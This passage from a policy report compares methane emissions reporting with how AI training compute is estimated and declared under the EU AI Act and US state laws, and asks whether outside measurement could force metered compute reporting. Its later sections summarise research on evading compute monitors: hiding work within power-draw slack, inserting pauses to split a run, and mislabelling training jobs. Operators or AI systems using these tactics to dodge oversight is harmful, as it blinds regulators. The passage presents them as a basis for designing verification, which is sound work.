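According to official documents, Canada added aerial survey data to its national totals in 2024 because measurements had contradicted the inventory. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Technical overview of changes to British Columbia's oil and gas methane emissions* (2024) describes one of the surveys, in which Carleton University researchers flew over 508 sites in the province in September and October 2021. The sites included 60% of the province's active facilities and 10% of its active wells. Where the researchers detected methane, they measured the site again on another day. Their emissions estimate was about three times that of the national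 inventory, largely because the inventory had underestimated emissions from compressors, storage tanks and unlit flares. Tyner and Johnson (2021) had already estimated the province's emissions at 1.6 to 2.2 times the federal figure.

The federal and provincial governments had paid for the 2021 flights, so outsiders were not forcing unwelcome evidence on officials. Environment and Climate Change Canada had also promised better estimates in advance, in its *Review of Canada's methane regulations for the upstream oil and gas sector*. Its inventory staff later wrote a scientific paper with atmospheric researchers, according to *Hybrid Framework for Tracking Canada's Oil and Gas Methane Emissions*.

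The new methods for upstream oil and gas added 17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to the 2021 total. Pottens and Seymour (2024), in *Improving Canada's emissions inventory*, report that methane estimates for the past decade rose by roughly 26% in Alberta, 25% in British Columbia and 54% in Saskatchewan. The increase in British Columbia is much smaller than the threefold gap found in 2021, partly because the government used the measurements only for certain sources. It also had no comparable measurements from before 2020, so it estimated earlier emissions from facility counts and production data.

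In its summary of the 2024 inventory, Environment and Climate Change Canada cites ten studies from 2017 onwards as evidence that the traditional methods may underestimate some sources. The same party governed throughout those years, so a change of government can't explain why the correction came in 2024 instead of 2018.

Better measurement techniques probably explain why Canada could start using measurements in its national inventory, and more detailed results seem to have mattered more than cheaper ones. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *National Inventory Report 1990–2023* (2025) explains that earlier surveys typically produced totals for regions or whole facilities, but a national inventory needs a figure for each type of source. In 2023 the Carleton researchers published a method for dividing aerial measurements among tanks, compressors, flares and other equipment. The government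 could then replace individual figures in its inventory with ones based on measurements.

### The cost of admitting the error

The correction was also less costly for Canada than it first appears. The Canadian Climate Institute's *Evidence of progress* (2024) points out that the new methods raised the estimate for 2005, the baseline for Canada's 2030 climate target, so the target level rose too. Recalculations of all kinds added 29 million tonnes to the national total for 2005 and 28 million to the total for 2021. Canada aims to cut emissions by at least 40% from the 2005 level, so the higher baseline allows it to emit more in 2030:

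29 × 0.6 ≈ 17 million tonnes

The cut Canada still had to make therefore grew by about 11 million tonnes instead of 28 million. An American company facing the methane charge would have had no such relief, because its threshold depended on how much gas it sold, not on its past emissions.

Later editions showed a larger decline in Canada's fugitive emissions, nearly all of which come from oil and gas. The 2024 edition put the decline between 2005 and 2022 at 23%, while Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Executive summary of the report* (2026) puts it at 32%. The government has warned that a 2020 change in how companies report vented gas may have exaggerated the decline.

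Canada changed its own calculations without requiring companies to measure whole sites. The inventory still relies heavily on the gas volumes that companies report, and the 2026 edition describes the aerial data as "partially included". Stricter emission rules have taken longer. In April 2026 the environment minister's office was still promising enhanced methane regulations, according to The Canadian Press, and former minister Steven Guilbeault warned against delaying them by five years (Murray, 2026, *Canada's emissions reductions slowed in 2024*).

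Alberta did not follow the federal government in using aerial surveys. The Pembina Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank that supports stronger methane rules, reports that the federal estimate of Alberta's oil and gas methane for 2023 was 1.9 times the province's own. Both governments had access to the same surveys, so a difference in evidence can't explain why only one used them.

A government may also have a reason to keep the lower figure. *Saskatchewan's oil and gas methane* found that the province appeared to have exceeded its reduction target, but that its inventory was 30% to 40% too low. Accepting the aerial measurements could have meant missing the target.

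### Europe and the power of buyers

The measurements' influence on the EU is harder to tell. The regulation's recitals criticise default emission factors but cite no aerial survey. CSIS's *Transatlantic Efforts to Cut Methane Emissions* lists evidence of undercounting as one of several reasons for the growing interest in methane, alongside the chance to slow warming quickly. The Clean Air Task Force takes some of the credit in *Led Efforts to Cut Methane Around the World*, which describes three years of research, campaigning and lobbying. As an advocacy group, it has an interest in presenting its work as decisive, but its account suggests that the research needed organised supporters to reach lawmakers.

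The EU's import rules are also the best test of whether a buyer can make foreign producers measure their emissions, but they have not started yet. Negotiators postponed them while energy prices were high and exporters were objecting. Carreras and colleagues tell governments that adopting OGMP 2.0's methods can help their producers reach export markets and obtain finance. That incentive is plausible, but the delay suggests that a buyer has little leverage when it urgently needs the fuel.

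### The conditions that the cases support

Measurements were enough to change the government's own methane estimates in the United States in 2016 and in Canada in 2024. Officials could make both corrections without passing a new law or charging companies. Requiring companies to measure their emissions took a statute or an emission limit in addition to such measurements.

| Condition | Support | Evidence |
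|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe the quantity | Well supported | Both corrections to national inventories relied on measurements independent of companies' reports; in Texas and Alberta, similar evidence was not enough |
| Different methods repeatedly give the same finding | Weakly supported | Canada cited ten studies, but Colorado acted without a large, consistent gap in its own fields |
| Measurement can attach to a legal duty | Well supported | Colorado's cap and the 2022 US law both came before the rules for better data |
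| A buyer or regulator can refuse access | Weakly supported | The EU postponed its import test, so no producer has yet lost access for failing it |
| The results match the categories in the official report | Weakly supported | Canada used aerial data once researchers could divide them by source, but this is a single case |
| The government in power wants the figures | Well supported | US federal policy reversed with changes of president, and Alberta and the Canadian government responded differently to the same surveys |

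A legal duty makes a reporting rule harder to remove but doesn't guarantee that it will last, as the EPA's proposal to suspend most Subpart W reports shows.

All of these cases involved some evidence of underreporting, so they can't show whether governments would have required measurements without it. The EU's continuous measurement rule for underground coal mines, where operators already monitored methane for safety, suggests governments sometimes might. They may need less outside evidence to require metered figures when companies already have the meters.

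## How AI training compute is counted and declared

AI developers already have the tools to measure training compute. The software that manages a training run logs which chips it used and for how long, and the chips can record how heavily they were used. But the EU's AI Act, the law that most directly requires a compute figure, accepts an estimate that the developer calculates before training begins.

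Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that chips carry out to train a model. Regulators write these totals as powers of ten, such as 10²⁵, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

### Why regulators ask about compute

Regulators can't test what a model can do before it exists, although that would be the ideal basis for their rules. A developer can estimate training compute in advance because it has to reserve the chips. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small companies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes these arguments and adds that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could check the figure without learning a model's design.

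The same paper acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. A weather model can take enormous compute and pose little danger, while some models that took far less compute could be dangerous. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that training methods have improved so quickly that compute is no longer a sufficient guide to a model's abilities.

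### Which laws set compute thresholds

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how the Commission interprets the AI Act. A model usually counts as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document how it built the model. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. It can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence.

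These duties began in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with a similar law in Illinois and finds that all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while giving government bodies the power to verify it. But SB 53 uses compute only to decide which models and developers it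 covers. Companies don't have to declare how much they used, so the state has no figure to compare with other evidence.

A developer that calculates a training compute total just under the EU threshold doesn't have to notify anyone. These calculations most need checking, but regulators are least likely to see them, because the Commission's AI Office can request the developer's technical documentation but would need a reason to do so.

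The EU threshold may rise, and the Commission can change it without reopening the law. France and Germany pushed for an increase in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

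### The two usual calculations

The guidelines let a developer estimate its compute by any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. It reports the total to two significant figures and describes how it arrived at it. The European Commission sets out two common methods. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve.

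Suppose a company trains an invented model on 6,000 chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that:

6,000 × 5,184,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns. D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it trains on, and a developer that uses the same text twice counts it twice. The invented model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

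6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The first estimate is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and the second is below it. With a 30% margin, the first is consistent with true totals from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, and the second with true totals from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the true total were exactly 10²⁵, either estimate would therefore be accurate enough.

A company that used the first method would have to notify the Commission, while one that used the second would only have to keep monitoring its compute in case the total later passed the threshold. As with the optional measurements in Subpart W, companies that can choose their method have a reason to pick the one that gives the lower figure.

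### Why the two results differ

One possible explanation is a common way of saving memory. During training, a model first processes some text (the forward pass), and the software then works out how to adjust each parameter (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token and the backward pass takes about four, which is where the 6 comes from. The backward pass reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. If the chips don't have enough memory to store those results, they can discard them and repeat the forward pass later. Repeating all of it adds two more operations:

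8 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This matches the hardware estimate. The Commission lets developers leave out such repeated work, so the company could correctly report 9 × 10²⁴ operations even though its chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Alternatively, the chips may have averaged only 29%, not 40%, and repeated no work. The hardware formula would then also give 9 × 10²⁴. A record of chips and hours would be the same in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right.

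### Which terms resemble emission factors

| Term | Value for the invented model | Closest equivalent in methane reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and running time | 6,000 chips for 60 days | Activity data |
| Peak speed | 10¹⁵ operations a second | A manufacturer's emission rate |
| Utilisation | 40% | An emission factor, if the company assumes it |
| Parameters and tokens | 100 billion and 15 trillion | Activity data |
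| Operations per parameter and token | 6 | An emission factor, but derived from arithmetic |

Utilisation is the least certain term in the hardware formula. When the Commission estimated the compute behind two unnamed models, it took the chip-hours from their documentation but assumed a utilisation of 50% for both. For the invented model, assuming 50% would give 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations and assuming 30% would give 9.3 × 10²⁴, so the company's duty to notify could depend on the assumed utilisation.

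The factor of 6 is more reliable than most emission factors because it is derived from how training works rather than from a small sample of sites. But it applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the invented model used 20 billion of its 100 billion parameters per token, applying the formula to all 100 billion would overstate its compute fivefold. The guidelines recommend the formula only for some dense language models, and warn that it leaves out work that becomes significant when a fairly small model processes very long texts.

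Calculated compute has an important advantage over calculated methane because a chip can't exceed its peak speed, while an open tank hatch can release many times what an emission factor predicts. The invented company's 6,000 chips could have performed at most 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days, about 2.5 times the hardware estimate. A much larger error would have to come from work the company left out of the calculation, like an emission source that nobody listed.

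### What a developer may leave out

The AI Act counts all the computation that a developer uses to improve a model before releasing it. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a more specific list:

| Compute used for | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Training that changes the model's parameters, including fine-tuning after the main run | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that another model writes), including data the developer discards | Yes |
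| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer builds into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score the new model's answers | No |
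| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The list doesn't mention training runs that crash and restart. As a general rule, developers should count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests that they could leave out compute lost in a crash. The hardware formula would include that compute unless the developer subtracted those hours.

Suppose the invented company had also used a 100-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, of which it kept 1 trillion for the 15 trillion it trained on. Writing text requires only forward passes, or about two operations per parameter for each token:

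2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 2 × 10²⁴ operations

Adding this to the 9 × 10²⁴ from the second formula gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. If the company wrongly counted only the data it kept, its total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴. It could lawfully bring the total back to 9 × 10²⁴ by making the synthetic data public, even though it would have used the same amount of compute.

The exemption for parent models could have a larger effect. A company could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a large model and then 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller one on its outputs. The smaller model would be below the threshold even though it had learned from a model trained with five times the threshold amount. The Commission would learn about the large model if the company released it in the EU, but the company could instead keep it for internal use.

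Training after the main run counts towards the total, but a single total does not show how much of it there was. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that for o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, this later training probably took less than 10% of the compute of the main run. Epoch AI also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it could have grown from a tenth of the main run's compute to the same amount within five months.

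This later training can make a big difference. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text after their main training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main run, when they may not yet know how much later training they will do.

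### Records that could replace the calculation

For metered compute reporting, a developer would take its total from records made while the chips were running. Four kinds of record already exist:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | Which job ran on which chips, and for how long | How many operations each chip performed | The developer |
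| Chip counters | How hard each chip worked | Which work improved a particular model | The developer, and sometimes the cloud company |
| Cloud billing records | How many chip-hours a customer paid for | What the customer did with them | The cloud company and its customer |
| Electricity meters | How much energy a building or group of machines used | Whether the chips were training a model or answering users | The data centre and its electricity supplier |

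The scheduler log and the counters would be enough to replace the assumption in the hardware formula. The log gives the chips and hours, and the counters give the utilisation. The company would have to choose the right counter, though. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip was busy, not the share of its peak speed it achieved. A chip can be busy 95% of the time but perform only 40% of its possible operations. A company that put 95% into the formula would then overstate its compute by a factor of about 2.4.

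Logs can also be used to separate training from other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of everything it runs, recording the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and purpose. The database is meant to measure how much compute goes into making AI more capable, but the same entries could be used to add up the compute for one model. Dean and Larsen concede that a company could cheat the basic version. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, a fifth of what the Commission allows. The 6% is their own estimate, and no company has yet adopted the system.

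Bills and electricity meters are harder for the developer to alter because another company holds a copy, but they are much less specific. The invented run used 8.64 million chip-hours, which would cost about $26 million at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. The run would be about 0.3% of that, so an outsider couldn't detect it in the company's accounts. An itemised cloud bill would be far more useful than the accounts.

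If each chip and its share of the cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the run would use about 12 million kilowatt-hours. If the building drew the same power all year, this would be about a sixth of its annual consumption. A yearly reading couldn't show what the chips were doing during the run's 60 days. Hourly readings could show whether they were running at all, which would help check a scheduler log.

### What developers already report

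Regulators receive very little of this data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources and energy used to develop each model, and to give the documents to the AI Office if it asks. Developers of open-source models are exempt if their models don't pose systemic risk.

The Act also allows developers to estimate a model's energy use, and if they don't know the figure, they can calculate it from the computing resources used. An energy figure calculated this way can't be used to check the compute figure, because any error in the assumed chip-hours would affect both. According to LexisNexis, the Commission has given more detailed rules on energy reporting a lower priority for 2026.

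The EU's separate rules for data centres, adopted in 2024 under its Energy Efficiency Directive, do require operators to report metered electricity. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report each year how much energy was used by the whole site and by its computing equipment. A cluster of 6,000 chips would be well above that size. But the reports cover sites instead of AI models, the Commission publishes only combined figures, and the rules don't apply to a data centre in Texas where a company trains a model that it later sells in Europe.

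Some developers publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute among activities. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. If that access included scheduler logs, the evaluators could check a declared total against them, but the arrangement is voluntary and the company could withdraw at any time.

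### How accurate outside estimates are

Epoch AI maintains the best-known public estimates of training compute. It calculates them from the developer's chip-hours, or from the model's parameters and training tokens, when it can find those figures. Otherwise it relies on indirect evidence, such as the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch considers, with 90% confidence, that its "confident" estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of about 30.

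These margins are much wider than the Commission's 30%. If Epoch estimated the invented model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and labelled the figure "confident", the true total could be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵, so Epoch couldn't tell whether the company should have notified the Commission. The same problem affects its counts of models. When the guidelines came out, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10²³, and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Epoch was therefore unsure about nearly two-fifths of the candidates.

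In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic later clarified that this count includes training after the main run, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

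One outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, revised a guess in the same discussion. Nesov had estimated that the main training run for Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The new guess assumes a smaller model and half as much text per parameter:

| Assumption | Before Kaplan's statement | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
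| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Compute (6 × P × D) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

These changes reduce the estimate by a factor of four. Nesov also lowered the assumed utilisation from 60–70% to about 40%, and now thinks Anthropic's chips used a 16-bit number format instead of an 8-bit one. Older chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips more than four times as fast. The Commission counts operations equally in either format, so an outsider who knew the exact number of chips and hours but not the format could still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

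Both guesses are above 10²⁵, so Anthropic's duties in the EU would be the same under either. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and only the old guess is above it. If the new guess is right, and later training didn't add much, SB 53's duties for frontier models wouldn't apply to these Opus models. Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the year's models, so Anthropic's largest could still be above 10²⁶.

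Kaplan's statement shows which way the outside estimates were wrong, but a ceiling of 10²⁶ doesn't show how far off they were for any particular model. Anthropic would also benefit from a low figure, because it would look more efficient and fewer of its models would fall under the American laws. Nesov's new numbers can't be used to check the statement, because Nesov chose them to fit it. The researchers who contradicted the EPA's methane inventory took their own measurements, whereas outside estimators of AI compute still depend on developers for many of the numbers they need.

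## Whether an outside contradiction could force metered compute reporting

Outside estimates of training compute rely on developers' own numbers, so contradicting a developer's report would require evidence from someone else, such as a cloud company or a regulator. Whether a contradiction would then lead to metered reporting depends on how closely the conditions for compute match those under which methane measurements changed the rules.

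Other authors have compared AI with emissions, but for different purposes. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes permits for physical compute modelled on the EU's carbon market. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would give companies tradable allowances for running models for customers, but not for training them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likens AI audits to the safety and emissions checks on American cars, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes nuclear inspections as its model. Applying the methane record to compute reporting is an inference from the two histories, and no published study supports it directly.

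### The case for the parallel

Declared compute figures, like calculated methane emissions, can depend on an assumption that nobody outside the company checks. *FLOP Around and Find Out*, which describes an attempt to estimate compute from power readings, points out that the thresholds in EU and Californian law rely entirely on developers' own reports.

Other companies also hold records of an AI developer's compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud companies could check customers' reports against how those customers used the chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals for chip sellers to report transfers and for cloud companies to report how much compute each developer uses. Nobody is invoiced for a methane leak, so in this respect compute should be easier to check than methane.

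Regulators also have leverage over anyone who wants to sell in a large market. The EU can regulate a foreign gas producer only through the importer, but the AI Act applies directly to a foreign developer that sells a model in Europe.

Metering should also be cheaper, because developers already keep scheduler logs, much as coal mines already monitored methane for safety. Buyers of computing time have their own reasons to want a reliable meter. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) proposes a metering system to make computing power easier to verify and price.

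### A power reading sets a ceiling

Suppose an outsider learns that a data centre drew a steady 100 megawatts for 30 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site has about 71,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that, the most the site could have done is:

71,000 × 2,592,000 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ operations

The developer declares a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is compatible with the meter's reading of 100 megawatts, because the run could have used just over a quarter of the chips while the rest answered users' questions. But the reading would be the same if the developer had used the whole site for one run and declared less than a third of its compute.

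The ceiling assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a test in which a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18% below the manufacturer's rating. If the actual figure per chip were also 18% lower than assumed, the site would have about 87,000 chips and the ceiling would be 9 × 10²⁵.

A scheduler log could contradict the claim. Suppose it shows that a single training job ran on 60,000 of the chips for all 30 days. At 40% utilisation, that job performed about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer may leave out calculations repeated to save memory, but that would lower the total only to about 4.7 × 10²⁵. For the declared figure to be right, the chips must have averaged about 13% of their peak speed, or up to 17% if the repeated calculations are counted. A badly run job could be that slow, and the chips' own counters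 would show whether this one was.

An itemised cloud bill could similarly contradict a developer's reported compute. A training run reported at 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 14 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so a bill for 43 million chip-hours of training would need an explanation.

### What researchers have tested

The energy a chip needs for one operation varies, which makes it hard for a verifier to improve on the ceiling by converting energy directly into operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found about 25-fold variation on Nvidia A100 chips, mostly due to the number format. Even within a 16-bit format, the energy varied twofold, depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. An operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

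In the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format. Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. With several extra restrictions, including a rerun of the declared work under known conditions, the verifier could reduce the worst case to 5.9%. If that result applied to the 100-megawatt site, the operator could still hide about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations a month, slightly more than the EU threshold.

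Detecting training is easier than measuring how much of it is happening. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that answering users doesn't create a similar pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a method to track this rhythm from a meter outside the operator's control.

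Two other projects looked at individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded a chip's power ten million times a second. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the readings that chips already produce. The results of all five tests were:

| What the test used | Equipment | Ordinary work | Work designed to evade the test |
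|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy (Kimpson and colleagues) | A100 chips | Not the purpose of the test | At least 41% of capacity hidden |
| A site's power rhythm (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected | 87% detected within a day, against the strongest strategy |
| Fast power probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 chip | 97% accuracy in separating training, other AI work and non-AI work | Evasion cost 28–69% of the chip's speed |
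| Built-in chip readings (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) | Telemetry from 152 workloads | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Operations estimated from power (*FLOP Around and Find Out*) | Two V100 chips | Typical error of 10.4% | Up to 41% too low |

The last result comes from a restricted test, so it may not contradict the first, even though its 10.4% error is well within the 30% that the Commission allows. The estimator had been trained on similar training jobs, and its opponent, who had also built it, could not change the number format or use more than twice the normal chip-hours. Inserting six-second pauses made the monitor count one run as four, which would matter a great deal for a rule about the size of a single run.

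The site-level method is the nearest thing compute has to an aerial methane survey. It could contradict a developer's claim that a data centre was only used to answer users. Hiding training would also take much more compute. In a small experiment, the most effective hiding strategy needed 93% more to reach the same result. However, Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm of training in the power data, and some other work has a similar rhythm. The method also can't show which model the chips were training or how large the run was.

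Other proposals would build the meter into the equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could produce signed measurements of a training run for use under laws such as the AI Act. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's data traffic. These proposals would come closest to metered reporting. But in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cautioned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many such technologies.

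### The case against the parallel

Computation, unlike a methane leak, produces no plume that outsiders can measure. They can see data centres, though, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a public database of large ones. Analysts estimate each site's power and chip capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that in November 2025 the database covered an estimated 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. Even complete coverage would give only each site's capacity, which is comparable to counting the valves at a gas site rather than measuring its methane emissions.

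Compute reporting also lacks the record of past contradictions that methane reporting had. Nobody has compiled a list of false compute declarations, and regulators receive few declarations that anyone could test. In the best-known disagreement, Anthropic disputes outside estimates, which it says are too high.

The likely causes of error differ too. An oil company can follow every rule and still miss an open tank hatch, so the aerial surveys discredited a method that the whole industry used. An AI developer has logs of what its chips did, so if it declares a third of the true figure, it has probably misread the counting rules or lied. A regulator could fine that company and leave the reporting method alone.

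AI companies can withhold the evidence outsiders would need to contradict their reports. Pilots could fly over a well to measure methane without the operator's permission, but the scheduler logs that record compute use are held inside the company and reveal how it develops its models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) predicted that companies would have to weigh openness about compute against commercial secrecy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) finds that AI firms are reluctant to give auditors access even to their models.

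Secrecy is the most serious of these problems, because the others would shrink if a regulator could see the logs. It is also the one a law can solve, by requiring companies to show the logs to an inspector without publishing them.

### The methane conditions applied to compute

| Condition from the methane cases | Does compute meet it? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can observe the quantity | Partly: they can estimate a site's capacity and may soon detect training, but can't measure a run |
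| Different methods repeatedly give the same finding | No |
| Measurement can attach to a legal duty | Yes in the EU; much less so in California |
| A buyer or regulator can refuse access | Yes on paper: the Commission has been able to restrict sales since August 2026 |
| The results match the categories in the official report | Only if logs identify the purpose of each job |
| The government in power wants the figures | It varies by country and changes with elections |

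The legal duty is the most promising part of the comparison. Colorado started checking companies' methane data because it had a cap to enforce, and the EU has a similar reason to check a training compute total just below its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. In California, an outsider would have no declared figure to contradict.

Matching the categories of metered and declared compute would take more work. Chip counters record everything a chip does, including work that the AI Act leaves out, so a metered total could be well above an honest declaration. Canada could use its aerial surveys only after researchers had divided the methane by source. Metered compute would have to be divided using the labels in the scheduler log, which the company writes.

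American policy on compute has already reversed with a change of president, as methane policy did. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so Kimpson and colleagues describe the requirement as temporary.

### What reconciliation would compare

A compute version of OGMP 2.0's reconciliation would compare a list of jobs with the total work a data centre did. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that if the jobs a developer can prove it ran add up to the full capacity of its data centres, it had no capacity left for a secret training run.

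The 100-megawatt site has about 51.4 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose its operator accounts for them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Declared training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 13.9 |
| Answering users | 22.0 |
| Research and safety tests | 8.0 |
| Idle or under repair | 3.0 |
| Unexplained | 4.5 |
| Total | 51.4 |

At 40% utilisation, the chips could have performed about 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the unexplained chip-hours, which is below the EU threshold. The site's records therefore rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, provided the labels are accurate and the chips didn't run much faster than assumed. If the company had ten sites with similar gaps, the total would be ten times as large, so a verifier would have to reconcile all of them together.

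Baker and colleagues set out three ways to make the comparison. A verifier could count chip-hours and assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently, estimate the total number of operations from physical measurements, or check that each job's power pattern matches its description. The first is the simplest but can produce false alarms. If the verifier assumed 50% utilisation and the company achieved only 40%, the verifier would attribute 11.1 million chip-hours to the declared run instead of the actual 13.9 million. The unexplained amount would rise to 7.3 million, and the verifier might suspect an undeclared run of just over 10²⁵ operations that never took place. Measuring utilisation would prevent this error.

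A dishonest company could label a training job as "answering users". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a check in which the verifier reruns part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. If the description is false, the rerun's result shouldn't match the original. Power use could provide a second check, since it shouldn't rise and fall in the same regular pattern at a site that only answers users as at one that is training.

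### An equivalence test for foreign developers

The AI Act already covers foreign developers, but EU officials can't simply walk into a data centre in Texas. A test modelled on the methane regulation would ask whether a developer's figures are as reliable as those the EU would require at home. The EU would first need a metering rule of its own, because today it accepts estimates from everyone. A foreign developer would then have to provide:

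- a total for each model, calculated from logs and measured utilisation
- chip-hours or energy readings for every data centre it used, including rented ones
- a comparison of the two, with an explanation of any large difference
- a statement from an independent verifier who had seen the logs.

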